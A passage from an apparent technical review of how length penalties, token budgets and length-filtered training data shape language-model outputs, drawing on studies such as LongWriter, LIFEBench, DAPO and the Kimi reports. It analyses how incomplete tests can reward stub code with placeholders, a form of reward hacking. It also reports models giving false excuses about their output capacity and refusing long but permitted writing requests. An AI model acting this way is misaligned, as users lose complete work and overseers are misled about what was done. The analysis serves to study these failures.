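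Under this formula, an answer with full marks on all three scores receives 7.6. If a rater notices that two sections of a report are missing and gives it 2 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence, the total falls to 4.7. If the rater doesn't notice the missing sections and gives the report full marks, it receives 7.6, the same as a complete report with full marks. Training could still drift towards omission by chance, but the formula gives the shorter report no advantage.

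The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness ratings was also weak, at 0.26 in the original HelpSteer data and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness. These figures aren't evidence that raters generally prefer short answers, although an overall correlation near zero could hide opposite preferences on different kinds of request.

The answers from Wang and colleagues' models barely changed in length, averaging 1,514 characters before preference training, 1,497 after PPO and 1,492 after repeated rounds of DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark that consists mostly of difficult coding problems, the score rose from 39.6 to 39.9 with PPO and to 42.5 with repeated DPO. So removing length from the reward did not by itself make answers much shorter, and there was no sign that it harmed coding. But the PPO run lasted only 64 steps, and a longer run would have given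 any remaining bias more time to show.

One step in the quality control could discard the scores of careful raters. At least three people rated each answer, with two more if the first three disagreed strongly, and the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most. They also dropped answers on which the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. These rules removed noise and considerably raised the measured agreement between raters. But if only one of five raters reads a long document to the end and finds a section missing, that rater's low score is the most likely to be dropped. Wang and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

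### When a stub beats a complete file

A linear length penalty can give unfinished work a higher score than finished work if λ, the penalty per token, is large enough. As an invented example, suppose a complete file has a quality score of 1.0 and contains 3,000 tokens, while a stub with placeholders for most functions has a quality score of 0.6 and contains 600 tokens. After the penalty, the file scores 1.0 − 3,000λ and the stub scores 0.6 − 600λ. The stub scores higher when the penalty on the file's 2,400 extra tokens exceeds the 0.4 difference in quality, which happens when λ is above 0.4/2,400, or about 0.00017.

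That threshold assumes every rater notices the placeholders. Suppose instead that raters who miss them give the stub the full 1.0, and that the reward model learns the average rating.

| Raters who miss the gap | Average quality score of the stub | Penalty per token above which the stub wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.00017 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.00008 |
| Nine in ten | 0.96 | 0.00002 |
| All | 1.00 | Any penalty above zero |

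Under the penalty that Singhal and colleagues used, each token would lower the reward by 0.0001 if σ were 0.3 and *N* were 3,000 tokens. The complete file would then win if every rater noticed the gap, but the stub would win if half of them missed it. So a penalty that does no harm when placeholders are conspicuous can still do harm when a function is missing deep inside the file.

Length bias counteracts the penalty. If the reward model wrongly adds 0.0001 for each token, the stub scores higher only when λ exceeds about 0.00027. In general, the threshold is the difference in quality divided by the difference in length, plus the bias per token. A penalty that exactly cancels the bias leaves the complete file ahead if raters have noticed what is missing from the stub.

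But a developer has to estimate the bias, and the curve that Zhao and colleagues found makes a straight-line estimate risky for long files. Suppose the bias adds 0.001 per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. The file and the stub then each score 0.1 too high, at 1.1 and 0.7, and an accurate correction would subtract 0.1 from both. But a straight line fitted to answers spread evenly between 0 and 200 tokens has a slope of 0.0005. Applying that slope to the longer outputs subtracts 1.5 from the file's score and 0.3 from the stub's, leaving the file at −0.4 and the stub at 0.4.

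A fitted curve avoids this error only if its data include answers as long as the file. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, answers averaged between 115 and 267 tokens, depending on the model and method. Their result shows that a straight line can be wrong even within that range, but it is weak evidence about the right correction at 3,000 tokens.

By the same calculation, longer tasks would suffer first. For a 300-token function and a 60-token stub with the same quality scores as before, the threshold is about 0.0017, ten times higher than for the file. A penalty of 0.0005 would therefore make a stub score higher than the complete file, but not higher than the complete function. In Gauthier's early tests, GPT-4 Turbo left out code mainly in the longest exercises, which fits this pattern, but a model with a limited ability to copy long passages would do the same.

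A higher score for stubs can produce the habit only if the model sometimes writes them during training, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. PPO usually also penalizes the model for moving too far from the starting model, which slows any change. A model that already learned to abbreviate code in pretraining would be more vulnerable to a badly set length penalty than one that almost always writes files out in full.

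### Padding or content

Researchers who design these corrections can reply that a well-fitted one removes padding and leaves content alone, and several results support them. When Zhao and colleagues chose training pairs for DPO with their corrected reward model instead of an uncorrected one, their Qwen model's average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174. Its win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. If the missing 80 tokens had contained much that users needed, the win rate should have fallen.

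Singhal and colleagues got a similar result on Stack Exchange by balancing the lengths in the data. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before PPO, and the judges still preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This is the best evidence that technical answers can become much shorter without getting worse, though the judges were language models and nobody checked whether the code in the answers was complete.

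Win rates are a poor test for missing work, because a judge that overlooks a missing function will count the shorter file as good, just as a rater would. Some evaluations adjust the win rate to offset the judge's preference for long answers. This makes sense for padding, but it could hide a loss when an answer is short because part of the work is missing.

IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, is the closest these experiments come to measuring completeness. NVIDIA used the same kind of template to generate training prompts, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. The correction by Zhao and colleagues raised the share of prompts that passed from 17.4% to 19.0% for Qwen and from 18.0% to 19.6% for Gemma. A linear penalty instead lowered Qwen's share to 16.6% and raised Gemma's only to 18.2%.

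The fitted correction therefore did not visibly harm instruction following, and the linear one had no consistent effect. But the models failed more than four-fifths of the prompts under every method, so the test had little power to detect new omissions. An answer can also have the right number of paragraphs but lack half the content. None of these studies counted missing functions or sections before and after a correction. Gauthier's syntax-tree check could do this for code if someone trained the same model with several penalties and tested each version on long files.

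Bu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a correction can go too far. In WebGPT pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, an uncorrected reward model scored the shorter one higher 19% of the time. That error rate rose to 44% after balancing the data and to 45% with ODIN.

Part of that increase was unavoidable. A model that always picks the longer answer gets every pair in the first group right regardless of what the answers say, as Zhao and colleagues point out about a similar split in their own data. On the pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, errors fell from 64% to 37% with balancing and to 39% with ODIN. The corrections mostly moved errors from one group to the other. If both groups counted equally, the error rate would be about 42% without a correction, 41% with balancing and 42% with ODIN.

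The chat model trained with the balanced-data reward wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared these answers with those of the model trained on the uncorrected reward. On questions where people tended to want more detail, the shorter answers won 20% of the time and lost 56%. On the other questions, they won 30% and lost 34%. Balancing had helped on Stack Exchange and hurt on WebGPT, so a correction that removes padding from some kinds of answers can also remove content from others.

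Bu and colleagues' adaptive method did best, with an error rate of 30% on the pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer. The chat model trained with it won more often than it lost on both kinds of question. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 after uncorrected training and 198 before reinforcement learning.

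## LongWriter: the length of training examples as a limit on answers

A model that sees only short examples in supervised fine-tuning may learn to write short answers even if no reward depends on length. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the length of the longest examples limits how much a model will write.

LongWriter investigates why models that could read more than 100,000 tokens of input stopped after about 2,000 words of output. The researchers gave eight models the same eight prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, and asked for between 1,000 and 30,000 words. One prompt asked for an article on the history of the Roman Empire. They set each model's output cap as high as it allowed and checked that no answer had reached it. When they asked for more than 10,000 words, the average answer became shorter because the models refused more often.

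GPT-4 Turbo was among the worst at reaching the requested length. On a second set of 120 writing tasks, its April 2024 version averaged 778 words when the requested length averaged 2,477 words, and 907 words when it averaged 8,000. Both averages are well below the model's output cap of 4,096 tokens.

### Three training sets

For the controlled experiment, Bai and colleagues used GLM-4-9B, an open base model, meaning it was pretrained but not yet trained to answer as an assistant. They took 180,000 examples from the data used to train its chat version and made three training sets, removing answers above a different length from each. They trained a model on each set and asked it for answers of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 words.

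| Longest answer allowed in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most informative because their training sets differ by only 1.9% of the original data, about 3,400 examples, yet the longest output doubled. The amount of training can hardly explain that. But people tend to want length in stories and reports, so filtering out long answers may also have removed examples of those tasks, and the models may have lost practice at them. The experiment also covers only one base model and a handful of prompts.

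This learned limit is less strict than an output cap, since the first model went past 500 words. It is also harder to diagnose, because the API reports a normal finish.

Bai and colleagues add that many developers build their training examples from the output of existing models. A length limit in one model can then pass to a model trained on its output, even if the second model's developer never chose it.

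### Adding long answers

To get long examples, the researchers built AgentWrite, a program that splits a writing task into steps. GPT-4o first plans the piece, giving each paragraph a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. It then writes the paragraphs one at a time, using the plan and all the earlier text. This raised GPT-4o's longest output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000 with no change to its weights. The quality score, which GPT-4o itself assigned, barely changed, though some of the text repeated earlier points. GPT-4o could therefore write the longer text, but it stopped early when it wrote in a single answer.

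The researchers used AgentWrite to answer 6,000 real requests for long texts and added the results to the 180,000 ordinary examples, so the long answers made up about 3% of the total. They also gave every token equal weight in training, because they found that averaging the error within each answer first hurt performance on long tasks. With that averaging, a token in a 10,000-token answer counts for a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. A developer who averages by answer may therefore weaken the effect of long examples unintentionally.

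The LongWriter paper scored length from 0 to 100, with 0 for any answer less than a third as long as requested. On requests for 4,000 words or more, GLM-4-9B scored 0 after training on the ordinary examples alone and 80.3 after training that included the long ones. The second model, LongWriter-9B, averaged 7,528 words when the requests averaged 8,000. It also stayed close to the requested length on short requests, averaging 326 words when the requests averaged 294.

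LongWriter-9B and a similar model based on Llama 3.1 reached a new limit between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The researchers think this is probably because the training data had fewer than 100 answers of 20,000 words or more.

Bai and colleagues also took 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, had a model invent an instruction for each, and trained on those pairs instead. The new model still scored 0 on the longest requests, although its examples ran from 2,000 to 32,000 words. They blame messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users. Long examples are therefore not enough by themselves, and the model apparently has to see long answers to the kinds of requests that users make.

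### How a model learns to stop

Fine-tuning teaches a model when to generate the end token that closes its answer, just as it teaches every other token. In the training set that Bai and colleagues capped at 500 words per answer, every answer that reaches 450 words ends within the next 50. The model learns that an answer of this length is nearly over, and no example shows it how to continue past 500 words. It can learn this limit without a length penalty or raters who prefer short answers.

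Small changes in the probability of stopping have large effects over a long text. In a hypothetical example, a model with a 2% chance of stopping at the end of each paragraph will write at least 20 more paragraphs about two-thirds of the time. If the chance is 20%, it will do so about 1% of the time.

Bai and colleagues did not measure the end token's probability, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did so for several open models in *LIFEBench*, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. They changed only the length requested in the prompt. On requests for up to 2,048 words, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B gave longer answers when the end token was less probable. On requests for much longer answers, this trend often reversed. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned what a request for 500 words means but had rarely seen one for 8,000.

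The problem predates chatbots. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on machine translation that documented premature stopping and attributed part of the poor performance to the lengths of the training examples. He, Yang and colleagues also more than doubled a model's average output length without retraining it, by making certain tokens associated with known failures less likely during generation.

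### Requested and actual length

Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words, covering questions, summaries, reasoning and creative writing. The table shows approximate average answer lengths for English requests for an exact number of words, calculated from their published percentage errors.

| Model | 1,024 words requested | 2,048 requested | 4,096 requested | 8,192 requested |
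|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 900 |
| o3-mini | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,300 | 1,600 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 900 | 1,600 | 2,600 | 4,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,500 | 2,800 | 4,800 | 6,800 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,000 words no matter how much more the user requested. A learned stopping point would produce this pattern, but so could a length penalty in later training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more as the requested length grew, but fell further short of it.

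The sudden drop for OpenAI's o3-mini has a different cause. The model followed requests for 4,096 words closely but refused many requests for 8,192. Zhang and colleagues class these refusals as "lazy strategies", along with answers that describe the full text as impossible and provide an outline, a summary or an opening section instead. On average, lazy strategies made up more than 10% of answers to requests for 8,192 words, but almost none at 1,024 words or below. The researchers suspect that safety training taught OpenAI's models to refuse too readily, though they did not test this.

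The excuses were sometimes false. OpenAI's o1-mini claimed that a piece of 8,192 words exceeded the capacity of a single response, although its output cap was 65,536 tokens. The researchers found these answers by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to", so the count leaves out answers that were too short but contained no such phrase.

Models also estimate the length of their own answers poorly. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a word count at the end of each answer, models tended to overestimate the length of answers that fell short of long targets. GLM-4-9B's chat version gave whatever word count the user had requested. A model that overestimates its word count could stop too early. But random miscounting would not readily explain why GPT-4o's answers stayed near 1,000 words even when the requested length varied eightfold.

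*LongWeave* (2025), another benchmark of long writing, also found that models fell further short as the target length grew. When the target was 8,000 tokens, Qwen-long averaged 1,734 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output averaged 1,585. The Qwen3 models controlled length better than the older Qwen2.5 series. All of these results come from models of 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

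Changing the prompt can remove most of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues gave four models outlines resembling a book's table of contents to plan creative pieces of 8,192 words. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 85% to 16%, and the other three models ended with errors between 9% and 11%. An outline may help because it splits one unfamiliar task into sections of ordinary length, much as AgentWrite does.

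### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Bai and colleagues about where the problem begins. They asked four base models for 8,192 words, with example exchanges in the prompt to show the models how to respond. Average answer length ranged from 567 words for GLM-4-9B to 1,090 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some answers contained refusals, including 21% of GLM-4-9B's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortfall arises mainly in pretraining, perhaps because the data contain too few long texts.

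This test does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining. A base model imitates the examples in its prompt, and the published description does not give their length. If they were short, they could have had the same effect as short fine-tuning examples. Bai and colleagues also started from GLM-4-9B, and its longest output ranged from about 600 words to more than 10,000 depending on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining may make a model tend to stop early, but it did not set the limit.

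Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write at length. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B without long example answers. Another model estimated a suitable length for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. Answers in that range scored 1 for length, and shorter ones scored proportionally less, so 1,350 words scored 0.5. Answers that were too long also scored lower. Separate rewards covered writing quality and format, with a penalty for repetition so that the model could not reach the target length by repeating the same paragraph.

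Reinforcement learning beat supervised training on data that included the long examples from *LongWriter*, with a rating of 1,221 against 964 on a set of writing tasks. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage of reinforcement learning, but the model rated 1,221 also planned its answer before writing. The version without planning rated only 668, below the supervised model. The ratings measure which answers a judge preferred, so they are weak evidence about length. When the researchers first pretrained the base model on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, reports and academic papers, the rating after reinforcement learning rose to 1,447. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that pretraining matters.

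### From essays to code

*LongWriter*, *LongWriter-Zero* and *LIFEBench* all concern prose. Tests by He and colleagues included code, but they used models that were already trained, so the results do not show how the length of coding examples in training affects a model. The researchers asked for 100 items at a time, either chapters of a story or functions in a program, and repeated each request five times.

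GPT-4o mini wrote an average of seven chapters and 959 words of a story that should have run to about 20,000 words, but it got an average of 84.6% of the 100 functions right. It could handle 100 items when each was short, so the number of items did not stop it from finishing the story. The standard deviation for the functions was 30.8 percentage points over five runs, which is possible only if four runs were perfect and one had 23 correct functions, so the model could evidently do the whole task.

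Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three functions out of 100 right in every run. The score does not separate missing functions from faulty ones, but such a consistent result looks more like early stopping than repeated coding errors. In aider's tests, the same model often wrote so much code that it hit its output cap, so whatever made it stop after a few functions depended on the request rather than on a fixed length limit.

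Short training examples could lead to several kinds of unfinished work, but Bai and colleagues measured only length. A model can shorten an essay by covering the same points in less detail, and a reader may not notice that anything is missing. A model that has to return an existing file can't condense it this way, so it can only shorten the output by stopping early or skipping something in the middle.

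A model must have seen comments like "rest of code unchanged" to learn to write them, as learning when to stop is not enough. A length filter could make such comments more common in training. Suppose a data set contains two answers to a request for an 8,000-token file, one complete and the other abridged to 900 tokens. A developer who removes every answer above 2,000 tokens keeps only the abridged one. The model then learns to answer requests for large files with short versions that have gaps. This is an inference from how filtering works, and an experiment like that of Bai and colleagues could test it by training a model on filtered code and counting the placeholders it writes.

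The same experiment would need to include short tasks. Users of GPT-4 Turbo complained about missing code in programs of around 50 lines, and even a training set with answers capped at 500 words would still contain many complete answers of that length.

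## Token budgets in reinforcement learning: Kimi, DAPO and L1

Short fine-tuning examples keep a model's answers short, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks tends to lengthen them. A checkable task is one whose result a program can verify, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a coding problem with tests. Without a length penalty, a correct result earns the same reward whether the model used 500 tokens or 15,000. The model succeeds more often when it uses extra tokens to try alternatives and look for mistakes, so training makes such attempts more common.

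Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, trained a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The company's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), shows that accuracy and response length rose together during training, and that length grew faster on harder benchmarks.

Some of the growth can come from how training weights long attempts. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. GRPO gives every attempt equal weight, so each token in a longer attempt counts for less. Bai and colleagues avoided the same dilution in supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found that training could not effectively penalise gibberish and repetition in very long attempts, and responses grew longer as a result.

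Developers limit length mainly because of cost. Moonshot adds that people often dislike excessive reasoning. Long attempts also delay training, because in many systems all the attempts in a batch must finish before the model can learn from any of them.

### Attempts that run over the limit

A developer can score an attempt that reaches the limit as a failure, reduce its reward gradually as it gets longer, or leave it out of the update.

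By default, Yu and colleagues scored an answer cut off at the token limit as a failure. The penalty starts only at the limit, where one extra token can turn a success into a failure. Length varies from one attempt to the next, so a model whose answers average just under the limit will often exceed it, and training should push the average down until there is some margin. The researchers objected that this scoring punishes sound reasoning merely for being long.

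They then tried excluding these attempts from the updates to the model's weights. This removes the limit's direct pressure on length. But if complete answers to a task never fit within the limit, the model can learn only from abridged attempts, as happens when fine-tuning examples are filtered by length.

The graded penalty starts before the limit. Yu and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added an amount that depended on the response's length, *L*:

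| Length of the response | Amount added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| 16,385 to 20,480 tokens | (16,384 − *L*) / 4,096 |
| More than 20,480 tokens | −1 |

A correct answer of 15,000 tokens keeps its full reward of 1. At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, it scores 0.5, and at 20,480 it scores 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The penalty therefore encourages the model to shorten very long responses, but not to cut a 3,000-token answer to 600.

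Yu and colleagues tested these changes on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition for school students, using the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Plain GRPO scored 30%. They then added the changes one after another. Leaving out the overlong attempts raised the score to 36%, encouraging more varied attempts raised it to 38%, and the graded penalty raised it to 41%. The complete method reached 50%. Because each score includes the effects of earlier changes, these figures do not show which treatment of overlong attempts is best.

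Moonshot's training system for Kimi k1.5 limited the length of a training step without penalising long attempts. It could pause an unfinished attempt, save it and continue it in the next round.

### Rewards for shorter correct answers

Kimi k1.5 also had a length reward that applied well below any limit. Moonshot sampled several attempts at each problem and gave each one a length score, *s*, based on its position between the shortest and the longest:

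*s* = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct attempt receives a length score of *s*. A wrong attempt receives *s* if *s* is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can be penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short. Suppose three attempts use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. If all are correct, their length scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If all are wrong, their scores are 0, 0 and −0.5.

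The linear penalties used with reward models subtract a fixed amount per token, whereas this score depends on the lengths of the other attempts. Two correct attempts of 3,000 and 3,010 tokens receive 0.5 and −0.5, the same scores as attempts of 3,000 and 30,000 tokens. The shortest correct answer still gets a bonus, however short the answers become.

Moonshot multiplied the length score by an unpublished weight and added the result to the reward for correctness. The penalty slowed learning at the start of training, so Moonshot introduced it only after an initial phase. To make a version of the model that gives shorter answers, the company ran a second phase with the length penalty and a much lower limit on the length of each attempt. This version scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens.

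Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow a length stated in the prompt. They started from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each maths problem, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

Correctness is scored as 1 or 0. If the prompt requests 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly that length scores 1, and a correct answer of either 1,000 or 3,000 tokens scores 0.7. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0. This objective does not favour brevity as such, because a correct answer loses as much for being too short as for being too long.

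In a second version, the requested length is a maximum:

reward = correctness × [0.0003 × (maximum length − actual length) + 0.5]

The researchers kept the part in square brackets between 0 and 1. With a maximum of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. At about 3,667 tokens or more, it scores 0, the same as a wrong answer of any length. *BudgetThinker* (2025) describes a similar gradual limit, in which the length reward reaches zero when an answer exceeds its budget by a quarter.

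On maths problems, the average length under the exact objective was within about 3% of the requested length, though individual answers were typically off by about 18%. On other subjects, the average was off by 20% to 40%. The exact version was about one percentage point less accurate than a model trained from the same starting point with a 4,000-token limit but no length objective. The maximum version matched that model's accuracy.

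Training a model to fit a budget also worked much better than cutting off its reasoning. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than an earlier method that often stopped the model in the middle of a step to enforce the budget.

### Budgets in released models

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot used token budgets to train a released model. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot set a maximum number of tokens per response for each type of task, and it cut off and penalized any response over the limit. Moonshot explained that longer responses can help with complex reasoning, but that on other tasks the benefit often does not justify the extra tokens.

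Moonshot reported that the budgets made K2 significantly more token-efficient. It did not publish the size of the budgets, a comparison with a model trained without them, or any count of omissions. K2 is a documented case of length pressure, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether the budgets were too small for complete answers.

Moonshot reported in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that models trained under rigid token limits often failed to use extra tokens when they later had them, and fell back on "truncated reasoning patterns" for complex problems.

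Moonshot's remedy, called Toggle, alternates between two phases of training. In one phase, the model can use as many tokens as the system allows. In the other, the model gets the reward for a correct answer only if the answer fits within a token budget for that problem. Moonshot enforces this budget only when the model already solves the problem often enough.

Suppose the required success rate is 50% and the budget is 3,000 tokens. During the budget phase, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets no reward if eight of ten attempts succeed, but the full reward if only three do. The budget is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers, measured once at the start of training.

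When Moonshot tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, output fell by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. When Moonshot trained the model only on maths and programming problems, it also wrote less on science and general-knowledge questions, which had no budget.

The South Korean company NAVER used Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards in a larger model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the company trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact objective and then about 100 with the maximum objective. The budgets for the model's thinking ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

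These reports show that some developers, but not necessarily all, use length pressure in reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had withheld key details of how they trained the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

### What a stub earns

When only answers that pass the checker get a bonus for being short, the incentive to omit work depends on whether the checker detects the omission. A stub that passes can receive a higher reward than the complete program.

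Suppose a task asks for five functions of 200 tokens each, so the complete program has 1,000 tokens. A stub with three working functions and a 20-token placeholder for each of the other two has 640 tokens. The table shows what each would earn under the published formulas, assuming that the model writes no reasoning, these are the only two lengths in the group, and Kimi's unpublished weight is 0.2. For L1, the requested or maximum length is 1,000 tokens.

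| Reward | Complete program | Stub, tests cover all five functions | Stub, tests cover three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.10 |
| DAPO | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| L1, exact length | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| L1, maximum length | 0.50 | 0 | 0.61 |

If the tests cover all five functions, the complete program receives the higher reward under every rule. If they cover only the three functions in the stub, the stub receives the higher reward under Kimi k1.5's rule and L1's maximum-length rule. The two programs then tie under DAPO because both are far below the length at which the penalty starts. The stub receives the lower reward under L1's exact-length objective because it is 360 tokens shorter than requested.

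A fixed budget like K2's would treat the two programs equally if both fitted within it. With a budget of 800 tokens, the system would cut off and penalise the complete program, while the stub would earn full marks because the tests cover only three functions. Even if the tests covered all five, no complete program could succeed within that budget, so the developer would have to notice that the limit was too low.

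GRPO can magnify a small length bonus. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose half the attempts are stubs that score 0.61 under L1's maximum-length reward, and half are complete programs that score 0.50. After this adjustment, the stubs receive 1 and the complete programs −1, the same values that correct and wrong answers receive when a group is split evenly between them.

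DAPO would discard this group because it removes problems on which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. The model would then learn nothing from comparing the stub with the complete program. Without that filter, length matters most on problems where every attempt passes, because the attempts' rewards differ only by length.

Selecting training examples by length creates the same risk. As an alternative to the length reward, Moonshot tried sampling eight answers to each question and fine-tuning Kimi k1.5 on the shortest correct one. If the tests don't catch missing functionality, a stub can pass as the shortest correct program, and the model then trains directly on it.

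Toggle could also lower its own budget in this way. Suppose ten attempts pass the tests: seven are complete programs of 1,000 tokens and three are stubs of 640. If the developer sets the budget at the 20th percentile of passing lengths, the budget will be 640 tokens and every complete program will earn nothing in the budget phase.

How often this happens depends on the tests. For *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot had a model generate test cases for programming-contest problems, and kept a problem only if at least nine of ten known correct programs passed all its selected tests. This procedure doesn't check that incomplete programs fail. A stub would still probably fail a contest problem's tests, because the whole program usually contributes to one result. K2's training also included software tasks built from GitHub issues and proposed code changes, each with unit tests. Those tests may run only part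 of the code a user would want.

Moonshot removed multiple-choice and true/false questions from Kimi k1.5's training, along with questions that a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. A lucky guess earns the reward without the work, as does a stub that passes its tests. For K2, Moonshot added a check for responses that falsely state that an instruction was followed. None of these reports counts placeholders or missing functions, so there is no direct evidence that length rewards produced stubs in the Kimi models.

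### What models lose as budgets tighten

Models on small token budgets cut back on checking their work. Aggarwal and Welleck counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning. After adjusting for length, they found that words signaling self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. Counting words is a crude way to measure reasoning, but the result suggests that a model on a small budget cuts some kinds of reasoning more than others.

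Moonshot found that Toggle substantially reduced repeated verification and mechanical calculation while accuracy hardly changed, so much of what the model removed was apparently redundant. In coding, however, a reward based on incomplete tests could also train a model to skip a final check of the file against the request, because the tests may miss the errors that check would catch.

Shorter reasoning lowers accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. The long-reasoning version of Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 60.8% for the short version. On MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, the scores were 96.2% and 94.6%. Moonshot used several techniques to make the short version, so the length penalty may not account for the whole difference. In L1, the small drop in accuracy under the exact objective was also mainly on AIME problems.

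A penalty on long wrong answers can give a model a reason to stop before it has solved a problem. Suppose a model has used 16,384 tokens without finding the answer. Under DAPO's rule, a wrong answer now scores −1. If the model continues to 18,432 tokens, it will score 0.5 if it succeeds and −1.5 if it fails, so continuing raises its expected score only if the chance of success is above 25%. If it needs 20,480 tokens, the chance must be above 50%.

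*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in training a controller, a program that guides another model's reasoning and can end it. If the only penalty were for exceeding the budget, the controller could avoid it by stopping on unsolved questions. The researchers therefore also penalised wrong answers that left much of the budget unused. This discourages giving up early, but it would not penalise a stub that passes its tests, because the stub would count as correct.

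Moderate length penalties do not generally cause large losses of accuracy. Toggle cut output by more than a quarter, L1's maximum-length version matched its comparison model, and DAPO's score rose when the researchers added the graded penalty. These results are encouraging for developers who want cheaper reasoning, but they come from problems with checkable answers. They cannot show whether the penalties harmed anything the checker does not test.

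### Shorter reasoning and shorter answers

Most of these experiments measure the length of a model's reasoning, or of its reasoning and final answer together. A user who asks for a file may not mind if the model thinks for 4,000 tokens instead of 8,000, as long as the file is complete.

Reasoning also reduces how much a model gains by leaving out code, because Kimi k1.5's length score counts the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose a group of correct attempts ranges from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. Replacing two functions with placeholders would save 360 tokens and raise the length score by only 0.09. The model could gain more by removing one unnecessary check from its reasoning. A length penalty on a reasoning model is therefore more likely to shorten its thinking first, unless the requested output is very long.

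The written solution can still shrink. Aggarwal and Welleck found that the ratio of thinking tokens to solution tokens stayed fairly stable across budgets. At small budgets, the model often gave only the final answer to a maths problem. At the largest budgets, the thinking kept getting longer but the solution did not. A bare answer is enough for a maths checker, but it omits most of what a student who asked for a worked solution wanted.

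Kimi K2 is closer to the cases that users call lazy. Moonshot tested it without a separate thinking phase, so the budgets in its training probably applied mostly to text that a user would see. In that mode, K2 scored 89.8% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, compared with 88.0% for GPT-4.1 and 87.4% for Claude Opus 4. The budgets evidently did not make K2 neglect instructions in general, though IFEval is a weak test of whether a model leaves gaps in a long file.

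## Models told how many tokens remain: OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Length limits also affect a model after training. A limit can cut an answer off, or the model can receive the limit in its input and change what it writes. A model that shortens its work because of a stated limit ends its turn normally, so someone has to read the output to find what is missing.

### How a stop reason identifies hard truncation

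Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, tested whether nine models correctly opened and closed code blocks when writing documents. They capped each response at 7,168 tokens and excluded every response that reached the cap. They identified these by the stop reason "length", a code the API returns to show why generation ended.

They could not have identified which responses to exclude by reading the text alone. One of the errors they counted was a code block left open at the end of a response, and a response that the cap cuts off inside a code block looks the same. Without the stop reason, they would have counted errors caused by their own limit against the models.

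The rate of hard truncation depends heavily on the test's setup. Lee and Kang capped responses at 7,168 tokens because one of their models, Gemma-2-9B, has a context window of about 8,000 tokens and the prompt takes up some of it. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes. A higher cap would have cut off fewer responses, so one test's rate is a poor guide to how often another product truncates responses.

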